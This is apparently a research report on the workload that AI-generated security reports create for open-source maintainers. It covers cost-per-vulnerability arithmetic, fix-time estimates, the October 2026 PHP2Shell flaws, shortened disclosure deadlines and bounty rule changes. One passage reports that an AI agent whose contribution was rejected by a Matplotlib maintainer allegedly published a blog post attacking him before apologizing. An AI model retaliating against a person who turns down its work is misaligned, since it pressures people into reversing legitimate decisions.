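Reviewers complained that AI had moved work from the author to them. One team said it received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Another reviewer felt like the first person to look at the code, and several objected that contributors were feeding their comments straight back to a model as the next prompt. Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each contributor gains from producing more, but together they exhaust the reviewers' limited time.

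The study shows what developers complain about, but not how common those problems are. A search for "AI slop" mostly finds people who already think there is slop, and misses people who described good experiences in other words. Many of the posts were about colleagues in companies, where reviewers are paid. The researchers also collected the posts months before maintainers began to report the improvement of early 2026.

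The survey and the maintainers' accounts also have selection problems. Maintainers who get few reports have little reason to post about them, and the Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and those of partners such as Red Hat. This could exaggerate the burden. But maintainers who have quit are less likely to answer a survey about their project, which could hide the worst cases.

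None of these sources can show how much of the cost AI caused, either. Projects were receiving bad reports before language models existed. Al-Sakran (2026), in *Welcome to the strip mining era of open source security*, writes that Metabase, an open-source data analysis tool, used to receive about ten security submissions a month, most of them trivial or not vulnerabilities. Many were false positives from conventional scanners. The relevant cost is the increase over such a baseline, and few projects have published one. Figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project runs itself, according to an article for the Association for Computing Machinery covered by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Counts from a project's own tracker, such as Log4j's, are the most reliable part of the testimony because they depend less on memory or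 mood.

### Kinds of cost

The time maintainers spend on each report is the easiest burden to estimate. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Axios, for *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, that a report can take a maintainer two to eight unplanned hours. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. At two to eight hours each, Log4j's 50 reports would take 100 to 400 hours, or 8 to 31 hours a week for three months. The true figure could be lower, because some fakes take only a few minutes to reject.

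Besides taking up those hours, security reports interrupt maintainers' other work. A maintainer can leave a feature request until the weekend, but a security report might describe a flaw that attackers are about to use, so somebody has to look at it soon. Log4j's maintainers give security reports the highest priority for this reason, and they were trying to write thoughtful answers even to very poor ones. An hour of this work split into six parts probably disrupts their other work more than an hour in one sitting, but nobody in these accounts has measured the difference.

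Time spent on reports also displaces other work. The Log4j maintainer wrote his post partly to explain why activity in the project's public repositories had slowed since December. In the three months when 50 security reports came in, users opened only about 20 ordinary bug reports, so people who might never have used the library took up more of its maintainers' attention than its users did. He decided to spend no more than 20 percent of his Log4j time on these reports. As a result, reports that look questionable may wait weeks or months for an assessment.

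Some of those questionable reports will be genuine. A volunteer who triages reports for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, wrote on the blog of the software company HeroDevs about the risk of missing them. The volunteer was setting up rules to lower the priority of obvious noise, followed by a language model to select the reports that deserved human attention. Either filter could miss a real finding because the reporter's account was new or the model lacked context. The researcher might then give up, leaving the flaw unfixed.

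Wrongly dismissing a valid report could do more harm than all the wasted hours if the flaw is serious, but this harm is the hardest to observe. The maintainer usually doesn't learn of the mistake until somebody else finds the flaw. GPT-5 mislabeled valid reports in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which gives some reason to worry.

Finally, handling reports can exhaust maintainers and lead some to leave. RedMonk, an analyst firm, quotes Larson's warning that wasting volunteers' time on something they don't love, for nothing, is the surest way to burn them out or drive them away from security work. Accurate reports can be exhausting too. Describing a period when reports were better than ever, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that a growing list of possible security problems outside his control takes a mental toll.

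Rejecting a submission can also be unpleasant. Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the Python plotting library Matplotlib, turned down a contribution from an AI agent because the project didn't accept such contributions. According to Axios, the agent allegedly published a blog post accusing him of ego and insecurity, and apologized the next day.

There is good evidence that maintainers feel exhausted, but not that AI reports have caused many to leave. Neither the survey nor the personal accounts include a count of departures. Such a count would be useful because losing an experienced maintainer could harm a project far more than losing the hours that person spent on bad reports.

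Larger projects have more ways to handle this work. The kernel project could recruit more people from its many developers and find money for a full-time position. When Axios published its article in the spring of 2026, low-quality AI reports were still mostly going to popular projects. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project, Trickster, said he and others were "just praying" they wouldn't be next.

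### Why an accurate report can take longer than a fake

If a report names a function that doesn't exist, a maintainer can search the code, find nothing and close the report. If a report is accurate, much of the work comes after confirming it. Stenberg lists the steps for curl: verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss all this with the people involved.

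An ordinary bug needs fewer of these steps, but someone still has to reproduce it, decide that it isn't a security problem, explain that decision and fix the bug. A duplicate can be quick to handle if the maintainer remembers the earlier report. But if two tools describe the same flaw differently, recognizing the match may take almost as long as investigating a new report.

ITPro quotes Stenberg's complaint that the better a worthless report looks, the more time and energy maintainers spend on it before they can close it. A maintainer needs only one working example to confirm a flaw, but may have to follow every path an attacker could take to the code before rejecting a careful description of one. This is one reason Kroah-Hartman could laugh at slop that Larson and the Log4j maintainers found draining.

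Long reports take maintainers more time, whether or not they are genuine. According to Larson's *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, slop is no longer the only complaint. Reports now take longer than necessary to judge because they are about as long as a blog post and have more than five headings. Tarreau's patches ask reporters for a short plain-text summary first, without speculation about what an attacker might do.

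*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) reports that Stenberg said in October that the accurate reports curl received were often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. He doesn't call those reports slop, because the problems they describe are real. The paper does call the padding slop, because it makes more work for reviewers without helping them assess the finding. When estimating costs, it makes sense to separate the time spent understanding and fixing the flaw, which improves security somewhat, from the time spent finding the flaw in the text, which doesn't.

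### Hours per confirmed vulnerability

A project can combine these times with its confirmation rate to estimate the hours it spends per confirmed vulnerability. Let *p* be the confirmation rate, *V* the hours spent on a valid report (a confirmed vulnerability) and *I* the hours spent on an invalid one (anything else).

Hours per confirmed vulnerability = [*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *I*] / *p*

The part in square brackets is the average time per report. Dividing it by *p* spreads the time spent on all reports over the few that the project confirms. The formula can also be written as *V* + *I* × (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is the time for one valid report plus the time for the invalid ones that arrive with it.

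Suppose a valid report takes eight hours and an invalid one takes two. These are illustrative figures from the two ends of Robinson's range, not measurements. At a confirmation rate of 15 percent, close to curl's in its better years, maintainers spend (0.15 × 8 + 0.85 × 2) / 0.15, or about 19 hours, per confirmed vulnerability. At 5 percent, roughly where curl's rate fell in 2025, they spend (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 2) / 0.05, or 46 hours.

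The increase comes entirely from invalid reports. When 15 percent of reports are valid, maintainers receive between five and six invalid ones for every confirmed vulnerability. When 5 percent are valid, they receive 19, so spending one hour less on each invalid report saves 19 times as much time as spending one hour less on each valid one.

The time maintainers spend per confirmed vulnerability therefore depends heavily on how convincing the invalid reports are, so a project's confirmation rate alone isn't enough to measure its burden. At a 5 percent confirmation rate, maintainers spend about 13 hours per confirmed vulnerability if each invalid report takes 15 minutes, and 84 hours if each takes four hours.

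The formula also gives ordinary bugs no value. Suppose, roughly in line with curl's 2026 figures, that 15 percent of reports are confirmed vulnerabilities and 43 percent are ordinary bugs. If each vulnerability takes eight hours, each ordinary bug four and each remaining report one, maintainers spend about 22 hours per confirmed vulnerability, slightly more than in the simpler example. But those 22 hours include fixing nearly three ordinary bugs, so the time beyond the first eight hours is not all wasted.

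A falling cost per vulnerability doesn't mean that maintainers have less to do. The table uses the original eight and two hours, with weekly volumes close to curl's in 2025 and in April 2026:

| | Low-quality inbox | Better, busier inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 4 | 8 |
| Confirmation rate | 5% | 15% |
| Average hours per report | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | 0.2 | 1.2 |
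| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 46 | 19 |
| Total hours per week | 9.2 | 23.2 |

The project now spends less than half as long on each confirmed vulnerability, but its total workload is two and a half times as large. Most of the increase comes from the doubled volume, and some comes from the fact that a higher share of reports are valid, since valid reports take longer than invalid ones. If the project still received only four reports a week, its workload would still rise from 9.2 to 11.6 hours.

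Better tools could offset the growth in volume if they reduced the time per report enough. In this example, the average would have to fall from 2.9 hours to about 1.15 for the total to return to its old level. Baltes and colleagues argue that as long as a person must check or approve any part of each contribution, total review time will grow with the number of contributions. This holds if the time per contribution stays the same, but so far the maintainers describe volume growing faster than their tools have saved time.

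If the maintainers in the table have only ten hours a week, they can deal with every report in the low-quality inbox and will confirm one vulnerability every five weeks. With the better inbox, they can deal with between three and four of the eight weekly reports in the same time and will confirm about one vulnerability every two weeks, but more than half of the reports will go unread.

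## How long fixes take and what happens while findings wait

When reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, some wait, and the flaws they describe remain in software people are using. The measured wait depends on which event marks its end.

### Four clocks

Each of these clocks starts when the report reaches the project:

- **Acknowledgement:** The clock stops when a maintainer replies. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to send a short thank-you quickly and to promise only what they can keep.
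- **Patch:** The clock stops when maintainers merge a fix into the project's main code.
- **Release:** The clock stops when they publish a version that contains the fix. Time-to-fix means the time from the report to this point.
- **Installation:** This clock stops at a different moment on every machine, so the share of machines updated by each date describes it better than a single number.

A project can fix a vulnerability quickly but be slow to release the fix. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, for instance, most of the fixes that maintainers had made by mid-November were not yet in a release.

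### An average that counts only fixed bugs

The average time maintainers took to fix bugs is a reliable measure of time-to-fix only once they have fixed nearly all the reported bugs. While most reports are still open, the average is too low because only the quick fixes have had time to happen. For example, an average calculated 60 days after the bugs were reported leaves out any bug that will take 200 days to fix.

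Suppose a finder has sent ten reports over the past 60 days. Maintainers fixed four of them after 6, 10, 14 and 26 days, an average of 14 days. The other six have been open for 8, 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60 days.

A survival curve makes use of the open reports as well. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis when many of the patients are still alive. For each day on which a fix arrived, the calculation takes only the reports known to have stayed open until then and works out what share of them remained unfixed. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share of reports still open:

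| Days after report | Reports known to be open until then | Fixed that day | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 79% |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 68% |
| 26 | 5 | 1 | 54% |

Only eight reports count on day 10, because maintainers had already fixed one and another is just 8 days old, so nobody knows yet whether it will still be open on day 10. Seven of the eight stayed open, so the share still open falls from 90 percent to seven-eighths of that, or 79 percent.

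The curve stays at 54 percent unfixed from day 26 to day 60, so the median time-to-fix (when maintainers have fixed half the reports) is more than 60 days. However, maintainers took an average of only 14 days to fix the four bugs they did fix.

The method assumes that maintainers will handle newer reports as quickly as older ones, which may be too optimistic if they are getting busier. It also needs a rule for rejected reports, because these will never get a fix and counting them as open would make the project look slower than it is.

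In its May 2026 progress report, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported. Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the average, but it presumably covers only those 75, since the rest hadn't been patched yet.

The size of the error depends on how long those 455 reports had been open, which Anthropic didn't publish. Suppose they had been open for 30 days on average. The open reports then add up to 13,650 days of waiting, and the 75 patched ones, at 14 days each, add 1,050. That is 14,700 days for 75 patches, or one patch for every 196 days of waiting. If patches kept arriving at that rate, the average bug would take 196 days to patch, 14 times the published figure. Even if the open reports were only 10 days old on average, the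 average would be about 75 days.

These estimates are rough because the ages are invented, the rate of patching may change, and some of the 455 reports may have been wrong. But two weeks could be typical of all 530 bugs only if Anthropic had sent most of the reports just a few days earlier. The two-week figure is better evidence of how fast maintainers can patch a serious bug once they start working on it.

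### When reports arrive faster than fixes

A backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than maintainers fix or reject them. In the 164 days from May 22 to November 2, 2026, the total number of reports on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 3,491, about 21 a day, while the number of patches rose by 532, about 3 a day. The number of reported flaws without a recorded patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458, about 18 a day.

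At 3 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 findings, even if Anthropic sent no more. Patching alone would keep that number from growing only if they patched more than six times as fast.

The true backlog is probably smaller, because some patches have not yet been recorded and maintainers will have rejected some reports. The 4,458 reports are spread over as many as 680 projects, which would average fewer than seven each, but a well-staffed project may have no queue while a volunteer elsewhere has dozens of reports to read.

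Still, the gap between reports and patches seems to have been widening. The patch count rose by about 3 a day until early September and by nearly 4 a day after that. But Anthropic made more than half of its reports after late August, which works out to over 35 a day in the autumn.

Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. This can be a reasonable request even from someone who wants every flaw fixed. If maintainers are already working at full capacity, another report can only change which flaws they fix first, and they have to spend time reading it to decide whether it should go ahead of the others. A few serious reports may therefore do more good than a large batch that includes the same reports.

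### What can happen during the wait

A flaw is in the software whether or not anyone reports it, so an unread report doesn't by itself make users less safe. Waiting becomes dangerous when an attacker learns of the flaw before users have installed the fix. The attacker might find it independently, hear about it through a leak, or work it out from the fix.

Rediscovery is clearly more common than it used to be, but nobody in these accounts has measured how common. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes rediscovery increasing as models improve, but gives no rate. The Linux kernel's daily duplicates and the 18 already patched flaws that Garrity found on Anthropic's ledger also suggest an increase. The 18 are a minimum, because they include only flaws that somebody else reported or noticed and a project then fixed.

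To measure the rediscovery rate properly, researchers would have to follow a group of private findings for a fixed time and count how many other people found independently. That count would still miss rediscoveries by attackers, who don't file reports. Duplicate reports from researchers are the best available substitute, but they probably overstate the overlap for obscure software, because many researchers run the same few tools on the same famous projects.

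OpenSSF warns that attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits. If so, keeping a flaw secret until the release gives less protection than it used to, and projects need to publish the fixed version very soon after the fix becomes visible.

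### Fixes that miss the released version

Some fixes stay visible for a long time without reaching a release. Many projects maintain older versions alongside their main code, and a maintainer has to copy each security fix to every supported version. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security looks for backport gaps, where nobody has copied the fix. In an interview with Bressers, he said his scans had returned thousands of results.

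Nisimi thinks the maintainers usually know that the change fixes a vulnerability. But they have to copy it by hand to the versions they still support, because only they know which versions those are, and small teams tend to put features ahead of release automation. Some projects have a label that should trigger the copying, but nobody applies it or the automation fails.

Many of the fixes mention a security advisory number, and Nisimi found the most serious cases by searching for these numbers. An attacker can run the same search. These flaws are therefore public and labelled as vulnerabilities while even users who install every update are still running the faulty code.

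The thousands of results are candidates, and some could be wrong. For instance, an older version may never have contained the flaw if the faulty code was added later. But even a few real cases are a problem for anyone who measures time-to-fix by merged patches, because each would count as fixed while the older version still has the flaw.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on web servers. On October 21, 2026, the project released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

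The more serious flaw, CVE-2026-109618, involved PHP's limit on the memory each web request may use. When a request exceeded the limit, PHP stopped partway through its work and could leave half-built data, which it then treated as complete while cleaning up after the request. By controlling the size and structure of an upload, an attacker could choose when PHP ran out of memory, corrupt its data and take control. The attack worked under default settings in one common way of running PHP on the Apache web server, before any of the website's own code had run. The other flaw let PHP use memory left over from an earlier request.

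People had come close to the main flaw before. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, a security firm that reported the flaw, mentions a related bug report from 2020 that attracted little attention. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew of a working attack, and every repair the team considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure."

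Calif began its audit on July 30, 2026, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program. It didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI, and the foundation had arranged a scan with Mythos earlier that year. Calif found the flaw within days after asking questions based on a similar PHP vulnerability from 2004. On August 11 it reported an attack that ran code remotely, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24.

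So three parties found, within two weeks, a flaw that earlier AI searches had apparently missed. This suggests that the chance of rediscovery can jump when a new model or idea becomes available. However, Calif and OpenAI were working in the same program and may have used similar tools, which makes the coincidence less striking.

The dates for the advisory and the fix come from Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*:

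| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | 0 |
| August 27 | Private advisory opened | 16 |
| September 25 | Developers propose a fix | 45 |
| October 18 | Final version of the fix | 68 |
| October 20 | News of the flaws leaks | 70 |
| October 21 | Release | 71 |

The fix took 71 days counting from August, or about two years counting from the first signs in 2024. The 71 days included full-time work by several people the foundation pays, and the fix changed 390 files because so much of PHP's code depended on the old behavior. The security team was also handling other reports. From July to mid-October, it published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

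The project had planned the release for October 22, but the two CVE numbers began to circulate online at around 15:00 UTC on October 20, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies survived after the firm deleted it. The project brought the release forward to October 21. It didn't publish immediately because Linux distributors were still preparing their packages, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

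Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, covers a dispute over another embargo breach. The foundation says that Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, shipped the fixes before the agreed time. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Shipping early protects a company's own customers, but it gives attackers a fix to study while other users are still waiting for theirs.

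The leak also left defenders with bad information. Daubois writes that the most repeated advice, to turn off a setting for tracking uploads, applied only to the less serious flaw. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the temporary protection that the official advisory listed first for the more serious one.

*PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release and three days before the public leak. If Amazon correctly identified the request as an exploit attempt, the sender may have heard about the flaw privately or found it independently, but the request alone isn't enough to tell which.

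OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) gives more precise times, recorded by decoy servers. A request resembling an attack on the main flaw arrived at 21:57 UTC on October 20, about two hours after Calif's video appeared and 16 hours before the release. Because the decoys couldn't be broken into, their records don't show whether the attacks would have worked.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacks on a much larger scale began shortly after the release. By October 22 the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. Later in the month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*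 reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but no mass exploitation.

Operators rushed to install the fix after its release. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

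Many servers were running versions too old to receive an official fixed release. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks the remaining exposure by scanning the internet for the version number each server reports. It counts a server as patched on the day a scan first finds a fixed version, though the update could have happened at any time since the previous scan. Linux distributors often repair an old version without changing its number, so a repaired server can still be counted as unpatched.

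In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins can't settle this, because it has two possible explanations. The flaws may have been too hard to exploit on most servers, in which case some of the shutdowns were unnecessary, or the rapid patching and shutdowns may have removed the easiest targets in time. The reaction was easier to justify on October 21 than in hindsight, because a video of a working exploit was circulating and nobody yet knew how well the attacks would work elsewhere.

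### Shorter deadlines from 2027

Less than four weeks after the PHP release, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time before publishing the flaws it reports. The new periods apply to reports sent from January 1, 2027:

| | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply, before Anthropic contacts an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
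| After a patch, before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

The limit stays at seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic also has an unstated number of serious reports that have passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and it is giving the maintainers 30 more days.

Anthropic argues that the old disclosure period was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Neither assumption still holds, it says, because models can now help with the fix and another model may well find the flaw. A private report therefore protects users for less time than before, and a long deadline lets a project put off work that has become urgent.

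The main objection to the shorter deadline is that it doesn't give projects more maintainers. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the overdue flaws were still unfixed after 90 days, three times the new limit. If a volunteer was too busy to fix a flaw in that time, a 30-day limit may only make its details public sooner. Maintainers might also put Anthropic's reports ahead of more dangerous ones from people who set no deadline.

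Whether the shorter disclosure period helps depends mostly on how much it speeds up fixes. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that an attacker finds a given flaw, the chance over three months is about 14 percent, so fixing the flaw after one month instead of three avoids about nine percentage points of risk. But if the fix still takes three months and Anthropic publishes after one, any attacker can read about the flaw for two months before it is fixed. Some users can protect themselves by switching off the affected feature, but many won't hear about the problem or won't have that option.

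A strict 30-day limit could be too short for a difficult repair like the one to PHP. Thirty days from August 11 was September 10, more than two weeks before the developers proposed their fix. Anthropic allows exceptions, and says it will work out a timetable with the vendor when software is hard to deploy or the repair means changing a technical standard. The PHP repair was difficult because it might break many programs and extensions, which may or may not have qualified for an exception.

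However, a lack of time was only part of the reason for PHP's earlier delay. The team also couldn't choose between several possible fixes in 2024. A deadline might have forced a decision, but in the end the reports of working attacks did. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions, which should help with the next difficult fix, whatever its deadline.

Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure on maintainers. It says it will continue to include a patch or a temporary protection where possible, though maintainers still have to check any patch they receive. It also says it will continue to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

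The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Most of Anthropic's reports so far have gone out without outside review, though Anthropic may have checked some of them internally. If most of its reports had no human review at all and the mix stays the same, the new deadlines will cover only a minority of them. Zorz notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to the rest.

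## Changes in how projects accept reports

Maintainers can't stop people from running AI models on public code, but they can decide which reports to accept, from whom and on what terms. Many projects and bounty platforms changed these rules in 2026. If new rules can cut the number of bad reports, part of the burden of AI bug-finding comes from the old rules and is avoidable.

### Why weak reports pay

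Suppose a model writes a report for $1, and one such report in a hundred earns a $500 bounty. A hundred reports cost the sender $100 and bring in $500, so sending more is profitable even though 99 percent of them fail. If each report takes a maintainer two hours, the project spends 200 hours on the hundred reports, and the sender pays for none of that time.

Ending the bounty turns the sender's $400 profit into a $100 loss, but only if money is the sole reward. In the slides for *Brace for Upgrades*, a May 2026 talk, Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026) joked that CVE stands for "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer" and complained that people treat the number of CVEs as a performance target. The speakers develop four servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. In the example, the hundred reports would still be worth sending without a bounty if one credited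 CVE were worth more than $100 to the sender's career.

Few of the measures that projects have tried come with before-and-after data:

| Measure | What it changes | Before-and-after evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ending payment | Removes the cash reward | curl's record, blurred by better tools; a Google study of higher rewards |
| Reputation rules and caps | Limits people with no record or a poor one | Assertion only |
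| Refundable deposits | Makes a careless report cost money | Assertion only |
| Declaring AI use | Tells maintainers how the sender found the flaw | curl got few honest answers |
| Required reproducers | Moves checking to the sender | Google tightened its rule, then stopped taking most reports |
| Attached patches | Moves some of the repair to the sender | Assertion only |
| Opt-in scans | Lets maintainers choose to receive findings | Accuracy figures, but none on workload |
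| AI triage | Shortens the checking | Tests on old reports only |
| Public handling | Removes the work of keeping secrets | Assertion only |

### Suspended bounties

The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded curl's payments, had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. In spring 2026 HackerOne, which runs it, stopped taking submissions while it looked for a better way to support open-source security. According to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026), 80 percent of the money had gone to finding flaws and 20 percent to supporting fixes. That split is hard to justify once flaws are easy to find and fixing them is the bottleneck.

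The pause also ended payments at Node.js. According to Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties*, the volunteer project has no budget of its own for rewards but still accepts reports through HackerOne. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty program in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports," according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

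On October 1, 2026, Google's bug bounty program for its own open-source software, which includes the programming language Go, stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself. The program paid between $100 and $31,337 per report. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the "vast majority" were not valid, but Google gave no numbers. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the program still accepts reports about the supply chain. Google has promised an update in early 2027 but has not given a date for reopening.

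No one has yet published a count of what happened to reports after any of these suspensions. Curl's record does cover the months after its bounty ended, but tools improved so quickly in that period that the effect of ending the bounty is hard to isolate.

Projects that never paid bounties show that bounties aren't the whole explanation. NLnet Labs (2026), which has no bounty program, wrote in April that handling vulnerability reports had become a full-time job for the entire team behind its DNS server, Unbound. ISC, which makes the DNS server BIND, receives some reports through a bounty platform. *How to report a security vulnerability, 101* (ISC, 2026) counts 53 confidential issues in mid-April, 38 of them from outsiders, and only 12 of those came through the platform. But the count excludes reports that ISC had already dismissed, so the platform may have supplied a larger share of the bad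 reports.

The evidence is better on what projects lose when they stop paying for reports. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty program. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Google received about 37 percent more vulnerabilities a month after the change. The researchers couldn't firmly attribute that overall rise to the higher rewards, but they found a clearer increase in high-value flaws. Some of that increase came from experienced participants who turned to harder targets, and some from a few very productive newcomers.

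Cutting rewards would presumably drive away some of the same people. But the study covers a rich company's program before AI reports became common, so its result may not apply to a $500 bounty at a volunteer project. At curl, valid reports increased after payments ended, so any loss of skilled reporters was smaller than the gain from better tools.

### Making reports harder to send

Some projects and bug bounty platforms now limit who can submit reports or how often. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists many of the new rules. Node.js blocks newcomers on HackerOne who have no "signal," a score based on the quality of a person's past reports. Immunefi lets new researchers send one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Bugcrowd, whose queue more than quadrupled in three weeks in March 2026, permanently bans people who send reports in bulk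 in the hope of being paid for a few.

A reputation rule takes little effort to apply because nobody has to read the report first, but it also shuts out good reporters who are just starting. Stenberg writes in a guide on his blog, archived with *Scrutinize our assessments*, that most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters. Joshua Rogers was new to curl when he sent the list that led to about 50 fixes.

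**Deposits** penalize bad reports more directly. Cantina, another bounty platform, requires a deposit with each report to some programs. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI output and returns it if the report is an honest mistake. If the sender in the earlier example paid a $20 deposit per report and lost it 80 percent of the time, each report would cost another $16 on average, turning a $4 profit into a $12 loss. A careful researcher who wrongly lost one deposit in twenty would pay an average of $1 per report. Deposits work only if the platform can tell carelessness from an honest mistake, and they are a bigger obstacle for people with little money or no easy way to pay.

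**Declarations** are easier to evade. Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* proposes that AI-assisted reports include the prompt, the model, the version of the code, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and any independent check. The number of attempts would be useful, since a claim that appeared in one run out of fifty is more suspect than one that appeared in every run. But maintainers can't verify the answers, and a prompt is a poor substitute for a reproducer because the same model may give a different answer next time. Stenberg's guide, by contrast, says that how somebody found a flaw rarely matters to the security team.

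**Reproducers** give a maintainer something to run. In March 2026 Google's open-source program began to require better proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for testing open-source software with generated inputs. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes the change as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quotes is about proof. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) connects that warning with the October pause.

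The proof rule did not stop the queue from becoming unmanageable within seven months. It may still have made the queue smaller, and Google hasn't said how many of the later reports met the standard. A rule like this saves little time if senders ignore it and someone still has to open every report to check for proof.

Reviewers who demand proof can also reject real findings. Oyama and colleagues describe a case in which GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that had become public. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation, which GitGuardian could have supplied only by breaking into somebody's system.

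Some programs and projects now encourage **patches**. Google's March rule also accepted a merged patch as proof, according to daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports says Google*, and since October Google has pointed researchers to a separate program that pays for security improvements. The kernel's rules call for people who use AI to propose and test a fix where possible. Stenberg also asks for a patch, because he thinks one that gets 80 percent of the way to a fix still helps. The high share of fixes in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot is consistent with this advice, but staff also verified every finding, so the effect of the patches can't be separated from that of the verification. Bad patches create more work, and curl received one that would have added a vulnerability to sound code.

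### An economic model of the rules

Oyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether rules against spam help the organizations that run bounty programs. The model has four kinds of players: a software vendor, expert researchers, less skilled researchers and attackers. Experts and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws, and the main result does not involve them.

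The vendor first announces a bounty. Experts then weigh what they expect to gain by joining against the trouble of complying with the platform's rules, which the paper calls friction. They join until one more expert would gain nothing. Finally, the experts and attackers decide how hard to search. Attackers face no friction because they never use the platform.

In simplified notation, the part of the vendor's cost that depends on the experts is:

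Cost = *K* × (*A* × *D* + *E* × *b*) + *β* × *S*

*K* is the chance that the released software contains a severe flaw. *A* is the chance that an attacker finds it first, which does damage *D*, and *E* is the chance that an expert finds it first, which costs the bounty *b*. *S* is the experts' total search effort, and *β* is the triage cost per unit of that effort.

Stricter rules reduce the number of experts. Triage and bounties then cost less, but attackers win more of the races. In the main numerical example, friction rises by about a third and the number of experts falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Their total effort falls by only 60 percent, because the remaining experts search harder. The costs are in arbitrary units:

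| Triage burden (*β*) | Cost, lenient rules | Cost, strict rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

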